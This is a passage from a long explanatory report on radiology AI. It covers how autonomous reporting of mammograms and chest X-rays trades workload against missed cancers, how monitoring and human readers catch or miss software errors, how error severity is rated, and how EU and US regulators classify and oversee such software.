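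Radiologists would have missed some of those cancers anyway, so a programme also needs to know how many they would have found. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, counted the two groups separately. They applied Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer, to 114,229 past mammograms from one US centre, then simulated leaving the mammograms with the lowest scores unread.

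| Mammograms left unread | Cancers among them | Cancers a radiologist had caught | Healthy women spared a recall | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 49 | 30 | 2,444 | 99.9% |
| 75% | 223 | 141 | 5,803 | 99.7% |

Between the two settings, the negative predictive value falls by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the number of cancers that would be missed without the radiologist rises from 30 to 141. Those 141 are one in five of the cancers that radiologists at the centre had caught.

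The table also gives a catch rate for readers whom the AI had not influenced. They caught 141 (63%) of the 223 cancers in mammograms that Mirai would have left unread at the higher setting, and 30 of 49 at the lower one. A radiologist's reading of an apparently safe mammogram is therefore useful, though these readings also led to thousands of needless recalls.

Bernstein and colleagues considered whether radiologists with fewer mammograms to read might find more of the cancers they now miss. For illustration, they assumed a 30% improvement, but stressed that nobody knows the true figure. If radiologists left 36% of mammograms unread, they could conceivably make up for the cancers missed there by finding 30 of the 129 they had previously missed in the rest. If they left 75% unread, the rest would contain only 66 previously missed cancers, so even perfect reading could not make up for the 141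 lost.

Mirai may do worse than products designed to detect tumours, and it used only two-dimensional images, while the radiologists sometimes had three-dimensional ones, so the counts don't reliably predict how any particular product would perform. A company could still produce the same table for its own software, which would be far more informative to a screening programme than a negative predictive value.

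### Permission to report without a radiologist

Autonomous reporting came first in chest radiology. In 2022, Oxipit, whose software the Dutch double-reading study used, obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays by itself. The mark allows Oxipit to sell ChestLink in the European Union but does not require hospitals to use it.

A later paper, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reports that such tools have an average sensitivity of 97.8% and could close an average of 42.3% of X-rays without a human reading them. In one study of more than half a million X-rays, the share was 54.8%. If a fifth of 10,000 X-rays show something abnormal, a sensitivity of 97.8% would leave 44 abnormal ones unread, though many of those would show something minor. These figures measure the software's accuracy, not how patients fare when hospitals rely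 on it.

In September 2026, Vara announced a CE certification for what it calls autonomous triage. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the software is in Class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's risk classes for medical devices. The certification allows it to report clearly normal mammograms in organised screening without a radiologist reading them, but not mammograms of patients with symptoms.

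All other mammograms still go to at least one radiologist. In a programme that now has two readers, some women could therefore lose all human review while others lose the second reader.

Vara cites PRAIM in support of the certification, but The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading. It also reports that Vara has not named the organisation that assessed the software, and that the company's documents are inconsistent about how much of the German screening programme uses its products. None of this shows that the software is unsafe, but the published evidence for leaving mammograms unread by humans still comes from a calculation.

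AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that use of the new mode depends on national guidelines and clinical readiness. Vara does not expect immediate adoption, and neither its announcement nor the article names a programme that has switched.

### What monitoring can detect

Vara credits the certification to its monitoring system, ATMON. The company says ATMON sets and monitors each site's threshold and tracks changes in mammography equipment, system health, daily performance signals, and detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara presents this as the human oversight that EU law will require.

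Software can behave differently in a clinic than in tests. In ScreenTrustCAD, the researchers used older images to choose a threshold at which one radiologist and the AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. In practice the pair found 4% more. Dembrower and colleagues warned that there were no quality assurance protocols for detecting and correcting such shifts.

Monitoring should be good at detecting sudden, large changes. A typical site in PRAIM screened roughly 24,000 women a year. At that pace, if a new X-ray machine made the software classify 70% of mammograms as normal instead of 57%, the change would be obvious within a week.

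A rise in missed cancers is much harder to see. At the rates in PRAIM, the site's unread mammograms would include two or three cancers a year that a radiologist would have found. If a software update doubled that number, the site would miss two or three more. It finds about 150 cancers a year, and chance alone can easily move that total up or down by a dozen, so the additional misses would not stand out.

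If a radiologist checked a random one in 20 of the unread mammograms, the site would, at the same rates, find a missed cancer only once every six to eleven years. Interval cancers would reveal more, but they take years to appear. Pooling data from many sites would expose a general decline sooner, though a fault confined to one site or one rare type of tumour could still go unnoticed for a long time.

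Even perfect monitoring would miss some errors that a reader could catch. Suppose the software calls a 58-year-old woman's mammogram normal although it shows a small cancer, and nothing at the site has changed. The software has always missed a few cancers, and its makers and regulators accepted that rate. Her case is within the limits, so ATMON would raise no alarm. A radiologist might have seen the tumour that day. If a fault had caused the error, an alarm could have prompted the site to reread its recent mammograms and perhaps find her cancer a few weeks late.

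Monitoring protects future patients from a tool that has become worse. A human reader can also help a patient by catching a cancer that the tool missed while working normally.

### When there are too few radiologists

Part of the case for removing readers is that reading the lowest-risk mammograms finds few cancers for the time it takes and the false alarms it causes. In the AI group in PRAIM, reading the "normal" mammograms led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 94 false alarms for each cancer. At an average of 39 seconds per reading, finding each cancer took about 84 hours of reading time with one reader, or 168 with two. Among the remaining mammograms, one reader needed little more than an hour per cancer.

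Screening programmes have trouble finding enough radiologist hours. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, describes double reading as a growing strain given the global shortage of radiologists. AJMC (2026) quotes Gommers as saying that a lighter reading load could free specialists for other work and perhaps shorten patients' waits.

When there are too few radiologists to read every mammogram, software can greatly reduce the number of missed cancers by choosing which mammograms to leave unread. Radiologists at the centre in the Mirai simulation had caught 716 cancers. If they had left a random 21% of mammograms unread, they would have missed about 151 of those cancers. If they had instead left the 21% with the lowest Mirai scores unread, they would have missed 11.

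In the same data, leaving the lowest-scoring 75% of mammograms unread would have missed 141 cancers, nearly as many as skipping a fifth at random. A shortage of readers can justify skipping only as many mammograms as the staff cannot read, even if the software would label more of them normal.

The alternative is usually a late reading. The 11 women would be better off waiting, since a radiologist would eventually find their cancers. But a backlog delays diagnosis for the other 705 women too. None of these studies measured whether that is worse, which depends on how long the delay lasts and how fast the tumours grow.

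European programmes with two readers can cut readings substantially without leaving any mammogram unread by a radiologist. MASAI cut readings by 44% while a radiologist still read every mammogram. In the United States, where single reading is usual, cutting readings would mean leaving some mammograms unread by a radiologist.

That may be why some of the boldest proposals come from there. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, told a conference that the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulation allowed, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). He also said AI was now better than people at spotting breast cancers, but the evidence is mixed. In Stockholm, the software alone flagged almost as many cancers as two radiologists, whereas in Los Angeles the commercial system missed more than twice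 as many cancers as the radiologists unless it flagged over 40% of women.

*Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* is a reply to Katz by Rishi Seth, a radiologist and an executive at the software company Rad AI. Seth argues that removing the radiologist leaves the hospital, the doctor and the vendor to dispute who is responsible for an error. He also doubts the savings, because radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospital operating costs. His point about salaries is a weaker reply to the argument that there are too few radiologists, since a hospital with unfilled posts cannot simply pay for more readings.

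Seth's other objection is that radiologists don't just detect abnormalities but also interpret them in light of the patient's history. This objection is stronger for a complicated CT scan than for a routine mammogram, but it matters in screening too. A woman may tell the radiographer about a new lump that the software does not flag. Dembrower and colleagues say nobody should consider AI-only reading unless it takes account of symptoms, earlier mammograms and previous cancers.

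A shortage of radiologists could also make it hard to return a site to full reading when something goes wrong. If software reports 57% of mammograms alone, returning to human reading would more than double the number radiologists have to read, even with one reader per mammogram. A programme that adopted the software because it had too few radiologists might not have enough to take over.

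## Errors caught in time, caught late, or never caught

When software misreads a scan and no radiologist checks it, or a radiologist signs a report that repeats the mistake, the patient's doctor, another scan or a biopsy may still reveal the error later. Whether the discovery helps depends on how soon it comes and what disease the patient has.

### Near misses and incidents

Patient-safety researchers have long used the same words for different things. One survey found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event". *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) sets out a common vocabulary for the World Health Organization (WHO). An *incident* is an event or circumstance that caused, or could have caused, unnecessary harm to a patient. A *near miss* is an incident that did not reach the patient. A *no harm incident* reached the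 patient but caused no detectable harm, and a *harmful incident* caused harm. WHO's *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (2009) describes the wider scheme as an information model, not yet a classification, but a hospital can use these terms without the rest of it.

Runciman gives the example of a bag of blood connected to the wrong patient's drip. If someone notices before the blood starts to flow, it is a near miss. If the blood goes in and happens to be compatible, it is a no harm incident. If the patient dies from a reaction, it is a harmful incident.

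If the software calls the 65-year-old man's X-ray normal but the radiologist reports the mass anyway, the error is a near miss. If the radiologist agrees with the software, but a CT scan that the man's doctor orders that week for another reason shows the mass, the error is a no harm incident. If the cancer spreads before anyone finds it, the error is a harmful incident.

It is harder to tell when a wrong radiology report has reached a patient than when the wrong blood has. A radiologist might correct the report after it has sat unopened for two days, or after the doctor has read it but not yet phoned the patient. Two hospitals could disagree about which of these cases are near misses, and so count different numbers of them for the same events.

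NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* tells staff to grade the actual impact on the patient and not to speculate about worse harm that might have happened. Staff therefore grade a near miss involving a particular patient as "no physical harm" and "no psychological harm", and note how someone spotted the problem. They can change a grade later, which matters for a missed cancer because its effects may take months to appear.

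Searching the records for severe harm is a sensible way to count injuries, but it doesn't measure well how dangerous a tool is. The search would miss a cancer that the tool wrongly marked "normal" if a radiologist caught the error at the last moment.

Near misses also go unrecorded when catching errors is routine. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, one radiologist dismissed 5,242 of the software's flags in under five hours. A one-minute incident form for each dismissal would have taken another 87 hours. Yet Runciman and colleagues point out that hospitals can learn from how and why people make such "saves", so a department needs a quicker way to count them.

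### After the radiologist signs

A treating doctor who has met the patient may doubt a reassuring report. After several X-rays had raised no concern, Tracey's GP requested a CT scan, which revealed lung cancer. By then, nine months had passed since the first X-ray.

If someone notices a mistake in a signed report, a radiologist can attach a correction called an *addendum*. For *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022) searched a database of 13 million radiology reports and found 3,469 chest X-ray reports from 1999 to 2021 with an addendum. Most of the addenda fixed typing errors, missing sections and other clerical problems. Only 279 patients had one that corrected a missed finding or a left-right error.

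That is a tiny number. If only one in 20 of the 13 million reports described a chest X-ray, a 3% error rate would mean almost 20,000 wrong reports. Doctors may have corrected some by phone or in the next scan's report, but most errors probably never led to an addendum.

A later radiologist may repeat the mistake instead of correcting it. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, describe *satisfaction of report*, in which a radiologist accepts an earlier report without reassessing the images. If the first report repeated the software's "normal" result, the next reader may assume that a faint shadow is old and harmless. Conti and colleagues class AI's influence on this bias as theoretical, so it may not happen often.

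Specialists at a case conference can look at the images again, alongside the patient's history and any biopsy results. They can correct a false alarm or a wrong estimate of how far a known tumour has spread. But they discuss only patients whom somebody has referred. A patient with a "normal" report usually isn't referred, so the conference offers almost no protection against a complete miss.

Most patients do not have a second scan soon after the first. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data on lung clots, 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8%) returned for another scan within 30 days. For the rest, a missed clot would have gone uncorrected unless they had a different test or a doctor started treatment despite the negative report.

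Screening programmes invite everyone back, but the wait is long, at three years in England's breast programme. In the London data that Warren and colleagues analysed, 52 of the cancers that the AI had flagged and the arbitrators had dismissed were found only at the next round. Some of the women may have lost a chance of simpler treatment, while others had tumours that grew too slowly for the delay to matter.

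### When the correction itself does harm

Suppose the software marks a harmless lump on a mammogram, the radiologist accepts the mark and the programme recalls the woman. A week later, a biopsy shows no cancer.

The biopsy showed that the alarm was false, but the patient has had a painful procedure and a week of worry. Runciman and colleagues include pain and fear in their definition of harm, so this can be a harmful incident even if the biopsy causes no complications. NHS England asks staff to record the pain as physical harm and the distress as psychological harm. It classes the psychological harm as low if the distress disrupts normal life for no more than a few days and needs no more than one appointment.

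Every screening programme raises false alarms, and WHO's terms cover only unnecessary harm, which excludes the cut a surgeon makes during a needed operation. When a false alarm leads to a painful biopsy, the AI error caused unnecessary harm only if the radiologist would not have wanted the biopsy without the software's mark. Otherwise, the pain was part of screening. A hospital can judge this more easily if the radiologist recorded an opinion before seeing the mark.

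Some false alarms are never corrected. For example, the software and a radiologist might both report a lung clot that isn't there. The patient takes blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, and when a second scan shows no clot, the doctors conclude that the treatment worked.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data include follow-up scans of patients in whom a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged. On 54% of these scans, neither the tool nor the radiologist found a clot. Here too, treatment may have cleared the clots, or some may never have existed.

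### The same miss in four patients

Four patients arrive at an emergency department at nine in the evening. The software labels each scan normal, and a tired radiologist agrees. A colleague rereads the scans at nine the next morning and finds all four errors, 12 hours after the patients arrived.

| Condition | How long a late catch still helps | Effect of the 12-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung under pressure (tension pneumothorax) | Minutes | Probably fatal, unless someone at the bedside recognised it |
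| Blood clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism) | Hours to days, and the sooner the better | Treatment can still save the patient, who spent the night at risk of another clot |
| Broken wrist | Days, or up to about two weeks if the bones need realigning | A night of avoidable pain and a second visit |
| Slow-growing lung nodule | Weeks to months | Almost certainly none |

These windows are approximate, and some patients fall outside them. A nodule that looks slow-growing can turn out to be an aggressive cancer, and some wrist fractures heal badly after a shorter delay.

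For the clot, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a mortality of more than 30% without treatment and less than 10% with it. If the clot were missed in 100 patients and the error never corrected, there could therefore be 20 or more additional deaths. The two percentages come from separate publications rather than one trial, and patients with the small clots that modern scanners detect may do better than these figures suggest.

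The percentages also don't show how many extra deaths would result from waiting until morning, because that depends on when the deaths occur. If 20 extra deaths were spread evenly over ten days, a 12-hour delay would account for one. If half of them were spread evenly over the first day, it would account for five.

Doctors learn to recognise a collapsed lung from the patient's breathing and blood pressure, and to treat this emergency without waiting for an X-ray. A wrong "normal" from the software may therefore not affect the treatment, so a collapsed lung is not necessarily the most dangerous of the four for a tool to miss.

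The danger of missing the nodule depends on whether anyone looks at the scan again. The nodule causes no symptoms, so the patient has no reason to come back, whereas a broken wrist keeps hurting. Without the colleague who rereads the scans, the nodule could become the most harmful of the four misses, even though it leaves the most time for a correction.

Researchers who test report-writing software often grade errors by the condition alone. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz et al., 2026) gives urgent findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, a weight of 1; findings that need action but not immediately, such as a nodule, 0.5; and minor findings 0.25. Expected changes have a weight of 0. The weights also depend on the patient's age and the reason for the scan. For example, calcium in the aorta is normal at 75 but could call for action at 25.

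Weighting errors by severity is a reasonable way to compare two programs on the same X-rays, and far better than counting every error equally. But it doesn't measure risk in a hospital, because two missed nodules count as much as one missed tension pneumothorax whether a radiologist rereads every film or nobody does.

### "Somebody caught it, so it posed no risk"

After a near miss, people often conclude that the system worked and there is nothing to worry about. Applied to the 65-year-old man, the argument has these steps:

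1. The software missed the mass in his lung.
2. A radiologist saw the mass and reported it in time.
3. So the software's miss did not harm him.
4. An error that harms nobody posed no risk.
5. So the software's miss posed no risk.

The first three statements can all be true. The fourth is false because it assumes that the outcome shows how much risk there was. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong blood exposes him to grave risk, even if the blood turns out to be compatible. Runciman and colleagues state that errors increase risk even when no incident follows.

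The catch may also have been luck. In the example of 10,000 scans, readers who saw the AI result caught 4 of its 10 misses. Those four patients could truthfully be told that someone had caught the error, but the same readers, using the same software, did not catch the errors for the other six.

Whether a radiologist catches an error may also depend on the time of day. Conti and colleagues list fatigue, rapid reading, distractions and interruptions among the reasons radiologists overlook findings. A radiologist who misses a tumour in a busy session might have found it on a quiet morning. A hospital that knows only how well radiologists catch errors on quiet mornings will expect too much of the next check.

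Its managers could reply that they are not relying on one lucky catch. If their readers catch 95 of every 100 AI misses, including at night and on busy days, the readers remove most of the risk, and an assessment that ignored them would make the software look far more dangerous than it is. This is a good reply, but it depends on a measured catch rate, which the original argument did not include.

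A few catches are not enough to establish how often readers catch an AI's misses. Even if a hospital's readers caught all 20 AI misses in a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would extend down to 83%.

The sample must also include errors that nobody noticed at the time. A log of near misses leaves these out because it contains only errors that somebody caught. Its catch rate would be 100% even in a department that let half of all AI misses through.

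### Judging an error by how it turned out

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result depended on chance. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked students to judge a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation offered relief from pain and a longer life, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision more highly when the man survived than when he died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

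Two radiologists might each glance at an X-ray, see that the software has marked it "normal", and sign the report, missing a tumour. One patient has a CT scan after a car accident the next week. The scan shows the tumour, and a surgeon removes it. The other patient's cancer grows for a year. The hospital will probably investigate only the second radiologist, and may never learn that the first made the same mistake.

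Outcomes are still useful evidence. If patients keep coming to harm after a hospital introduces a new tool, the hospital has good reason to suspect the tool, and it must grade harm honestly to notice the pattern. But one good result doesn't show that a decision was sound or that a safeguard is reliable.

### What a clinician means by "minor"

A clinician who calls an AI error "minor" might mean that the finding hardly matters, that someone would notice the mistake, or that treatment would work just as well if it started a month later. Raters who aren't told what the workflow is each have to imagine one.

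In *TransXplainRRG*, Mondal, Pham and colleagues (2026) had a radiologist rate 100 chest X-ray reports written by their software. The radiologist judged that 48 reports contained an error with an immediate risk and 35 contained one with a long-term risk; 17 reports had both. Excluding errors about tubes, pacemakers and other devices raised the share of reports with no risk from 34% to 50%.

One of the immediate risks was a report that omitted a newly inserted catheter, a thin tube leading to a large vein near the heart. The catheter was in the right place, and the X-ray request had asked for it to be checked. A doctor who had asked about the catheter would probably notice the omission at once. The same omission could be dangerous if the catheter were misplaced and nobody had asked about it. A second radiologist gave the same risk rating in only 55% of cases. The weighted kappa was 0.446,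 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Agreement was much worse in Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues' *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026). Two radiologists and a senior trainee rated the severity of the wrong options in 169 multiple-choice radiology questions as low, moderate or high. Pairs of raters agreed 35% of the time, compared with 34% expected by chance (kappa = 0.02). The paper's finding that 72% of the AI models' wrong answers were of moderate or high severity therefore has very little support.

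These raters were told one part of the workflow, which was to imagine that a clinician had adopted the wrong option as the final diagnosis. They disagreed even though they did not have to consider whether a radiologist would catch the error. They would still have had to guess what treatment followed and how soon anyone would realise that the diagnosis was wrong.

Reviewers may agree more often if they are asked a narrower question than how harmful an error is. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, looked at errors that researchers had planted in 117 cases from a general test of medical AI. Because harm is hard to judge without a full patient history, the reviewers decided only whether each error would change the diagnosis or the care. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 69% of the cases. Excluding four kinds of error that fitted the question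 badly, such as invented evidence and overconfidence, raised agreement to 84%. But those kinds were picked out afterwards, so the higher figure overstates the agreement to expect in a new test.

Radiologists can also disagree with test designers about how severe an error is. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in reports and intended every one to be clinically significant. Four radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings to be insignificant. An invented finding is often something that would change nothing for the patient, such as a harmless cyst.

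Experts sometimes disagree about what needs correcting. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed chest X-ray reports. For 80% of the corrections to AI-written reports, only one of the three had asked for the change. The share was 85% for reports written by people, so the disagreement is not unique to AI.

A published severity score can hide disagreement between the reviewers who assigned it. In *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)*, two experienced radiologists scored missed findings from 1 (not important) to 5 (critical) and settled their differences in a joint review. This is a fair way to reach a single score, but a final 3 could mean that both chose 3 or that one chose 1 and the other 5. Even for harm that has already happened, NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December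 2024)* states that grading will always involve some subjective interpretation.

Severity ratings are most informative when the intended use is clear. Plesner and colleagues graded the misses of a tool meant to report normal chest X-rays alone, so no radiologist would have been there to catch a missed finding. According to the trade site ConsultantLive, the tool missed 158 abnormal X-rays, and half of these misses were clinically insignificant, 32% were significant and 17% were critical. The tool made critical misses on 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for radiologists. Plesner attributes this difference to radiologists taking the clinical situation into account, which the software does not do. RSNA nevertheless quotes him as saying that AI could report more than 20% of all chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice, presumably at a more cautious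 threshold.

Another approach is to grade each error by the action it could lead to. *MonteRET* (2026) grades an error in an AI-written CT report as "unacceptable" if it could lead to urgent action and "strongly unacceptable" if it could lead to immediate and potentially life-threatening action. For a false alarm, these grades are much clearer than "minor" or "major". But a miss usually leads to no action, so the rater has to consider what treatment the patient will go without, and for how long.

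Anyone rating an AI error should therefore record the patient's condition, the reason for the scan, who else will look at the images, and whether they will see the AI result first. The rater should also record when the next realistic chance to find the error will come and whether treatment would still work by then. They should rate the severity of the harm separately from its probability, and should be able to answer "cannot tell".

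Researchers could test whether these details help by asking clinicians to rate the same errors with and without a description of the workflow. If the clinicians still agreed no better than chance even with the workflow described, a hospital would have little reason to put their ratings on a risk chart.

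## What regulators and juries count as protection

Regulators usually have to judge a tool before hospitals start using it, so they cannot observe who checks its output. They rely on its *intended use*, the manufacturer's statement of what the tool does, for which patients and alongside which readers. If the manufacturer states that a radiologist reads every scan, the tool generally faces lighter demands than software that reports alone. Jurors judge after a patient has been harmed, and their verdict can also depend on how the radiologist read the scan.

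### One algorithm, several risk classes

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators coordinate their rules, published a grid for medical software in 2014. The grid assigns a risk category based on how serious the patient's condition is and how far the software's output determines what happens next. Software can *diagnose or treat*, meaning someone acts on its output at once or soon. It can *drive* care by helping with a diagnosis or sorting patients by urgency, or only *inform* care by adding information that doesn't prompt action soon. Category IV is the highest risk.

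The EU's Medical Device Regulation has its own test for software, Rule 11. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or an irreversible decline. EU guidance matches these classes to the grid:

| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives care | Software informs care |
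|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (EU class III) | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) |
| Serious | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |
| Non-serious | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |

If an assessor rates suspected lung cancer as "serious", the software that called the 65-year-old man's X-ray normal belongs in class IIb when it reports alone. It belongs in class IIa if it reorders the queue or marks the image for a radiologist. A rating of "critical" would put each version one class higher. Vara's software for clearing mammograms is in class IIb, which fits a rating of "serious".

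In all of these classes, the manufacturer needs approval from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks devices for the EU market. Higher classes face stricter checks.

Under Rule 11, the class depends on what a decision based on the software could do to the patient. The rule does not mention a second reader, so a strict assessor could put the supervised and autonomous versions in the same class. The grid does lower the category for human review, but by a fixed amount. For a serious condition, moving from "diagnose" to "drive" lowers the category by one, whether readers catch nine in ten of the tool's errors or one in ten.

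The US FDA sorts radiology software by task. Its four categories for computer-aided reading are all in class II, the middle of three risk classes, but each has its own *special controls*, which are extra requirements for things like testing and labelling.

| US category | What the software does | What the clinician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (CADt) | Alerts clinicians to a scan that may be urgent, without marking a spot on the original image | Reads every scan, including those with no alert |
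| Detection (CADe) | Marks places that may be abnormal | Reviews the image and decides what each mark means |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Assesses how suspicious a lesion looks | Makes the diagnosis |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Finds, marks and assesses abnormalities | Makes the diagnosis and decides on care |

To sell an algorithm for brain bleeds as a triage tool, a company must therefore show that the software picks out the right scans. To sell the same algorithm for detection, the company must generally also show that clinicians read better with its marks than without them. This usually takes a *multi-reader multi-case* study, in which several readers each assess many scans with and without the software.

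The reasoning is that a triage tool does not affect how the radiologist reads the scan. But the lung-clot tool that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied also worked as a concurrent reader. A triage tool can therefore influence a diagnosis even though its maker never had to test for that effect.

An autonomous tool fits none of the four categories, because in each a clinician still does the reading. Before a company could sell one in the United States, the FDA would have to either create a new category or approve the tool through the more demanding route for class III devices.

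### The case for going easier on supervised software

The argument for lighter regulation goes roughly like this:

1. An AI error harms a patient only if nobody corrects it in time.
2. A qualified radiologist reads every scan and can overrule the software.
3. So the radiologist will stop many of the errors.
4. Software whose errors a radiologist stops needs less scrutiny before it goes on sale.

The first two steps are true of most tools on the market. The third could mean 90% of errors or 30%, and the argument is much weaker at 30%. The fourth also depends on the downsides of scrutiny, since delaying permission for a useful tool can harm patients.

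In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to relax its rules partly on these grounds. Before selling most radiology AI, a company must submit a *510(k)*, a notification the FDA reviews to decide whether the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Under the proposal, a company with one 510(k) clearance could skip the process for later products. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that a triage clearance would have covered only further triage tools, while a clearance in any of the other three categories would have covered all three.

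In return, companies would monitor their products after sale and meet new transparency requirements. They would also sell only to sites that train their users, and those users would have to be able to read the images without the software. Every existing special control would still apply. According to *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the affected product types make up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

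Harrison.ai's strongest point is about patients who currently get no help from AI. Its *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* projects a US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with around 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks. It also points to rural hospitals, where a chest X-ray taken at night may go unread until much later. Manufacturers often offer US hospitals software that looks for far fewer findings than the version they offer in other countries. Harrison.ai has a commercial interest in these figures, but the point is sound. Counts of AI errors leave out cancers that radiologists missed because their hospital had no software, so a regulator who looks only at AI errors will overestimate the risk of approving it.

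### "Readily detected"

In its Federal Register notice (2025), the FDA lists four factors it generally considers before exempting a type of device. One concerns changes in the device that could make it less safe or effective. Such changes must either be readily detectable by users, by looking or by routine testing, "before causing harm", or not materially raise the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.

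Harrison.ai argued that radiologists meet the detection test because they examine the images the software has analysed. The FDA rejected that claim when it refused the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that the software's output may lead to a misdiagnosis before anyone knows the patient's true condition. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a correct mark from a false alarm without a biopsy, which harms the patient if the alarm is false.

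Radiologists may also spot individual wrong outputs without noticing that the software has become worse. If an update made a tool mark ribs as tumours, they would notice the same morning, but an increase in misses is as hard for them to detect as for a monitoring system.

In the earlier screening example, readers who saw the output caught 1.6 of the tool's four misses in every 10,000 women. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would catch one of the tool's misses about every 15 months. If an update doubled the misses, she would catch one about every seven or eight months. She could hardly recognise a fault from so few cases, and by then several women whose cancers she had missed would have received normal results.

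Harrison.ai's claim is more plausible for false alarms that a radiologist can settle by looking, such as a mark on a harmless skin fold. The company could also point to routine testing, which the FDA's factor allows. A hospital could run the software every month on a fixed set of scans with known diagnoses and notice a drop in accuracy before it affected many patients. This testing would miss problems with a new scanner or a new group of patients, because the set would contain no scans from either. The protection would also come from the testing rather than from the radiologist's daily reading.

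The FDA had other reasons for refusing the petition. It did not accept that one clearance shows a company can develop its next product safely, and it pointed out that testing a detection tool differs from testing one that scores a lesion the user has selected. The petition also gave the agency no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the agency cited both legal and public-interest grounds for the refusal.

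The FDA also reported that, over several years, it had put every 510(k) for one type of computer-aided reading device on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had a clearance, and the FDA concludes that experienced companies still need checking. Harrison.ai replies that if everyone fails, the standard should be re-examined.

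The figure is compatible with either view, and it would help to know what happened after the holds. The reviews protected patients if companies often had to fix or withdraw a tool that performed badly, but they mainly delayed the products if companies mostly reran their statistics and sold the same product a year later. Harrison.ai complains that the FDA does not systematically track how often companies remove findings from a product in response to the agency's feedback. Those numbers would be useful to both sides.

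The FDA suggested that companies use a *predetermined change control plan*, in which they describe updates in advance and then make them without a new submission. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said it would not solve the main problem, which is the evidence the FDA demands for tools that detect many findings. The company now wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone instead of multi-reader studies, because "clinicians routinely verify and contextualize AI recommendations".

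Multi-reader studies are slow and expensive, and their readers know that no patient depends on the answer. But they are the main evidence a regulator gets, before the software is sold, on whether clinicians verify its output and how well. The assumption that clinicians' review works is therefore a weak reason for dropping these studies.

### What radiologists wanted

Most comments on the petition opposed it. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, took a more conditional position, reporting its members' worries and listing the changes it would want if the FDA granted the petition.

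Members feared that the exemption would shift safety checks from the FDA and manufacturers to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for them. A large teaching hospital might manage the checks, but a small practice would mostly have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Members also doubted that experience with one tool carries over to another, so the College proposed that clearance for a chest X-ray tool should not exempt a chest CT tool. It also wanted public summaries of each product's performance, independent monitoring through a national registry, and a way to withdraw the exemption quickly.

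The College observed that when a radiologist disagrees with the software about a finding, the disagreement rarely seems serious enough to interrupt work and file a report with the FDA's database of device problems. The radiologist records their own conclusion and moves on. The correction helps that patient, but the manufacturer and the regulator never learn that the software was wrong, which counts against relying on radiologists to report problems.

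On reader studies, though, the College came close to Harrison.ai's position. It suggested that the FDA could consider testing the software's accuracy alone if only people qualified to read images without the software may use it. The suggestion assumes that someone able to read without the software will read as well with it. The ten readers in Taib's experiment were fully qualified, but when the tool's output was on screen, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed.

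### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU legally requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as *high-risk*. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body has to assess the device. Nearly all radiology AI qualifies because Rule 11 puts diagnostic software in class IIa or above, where that assessment is required.

The requirement will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed it from 2 August 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the old and new deadlines.

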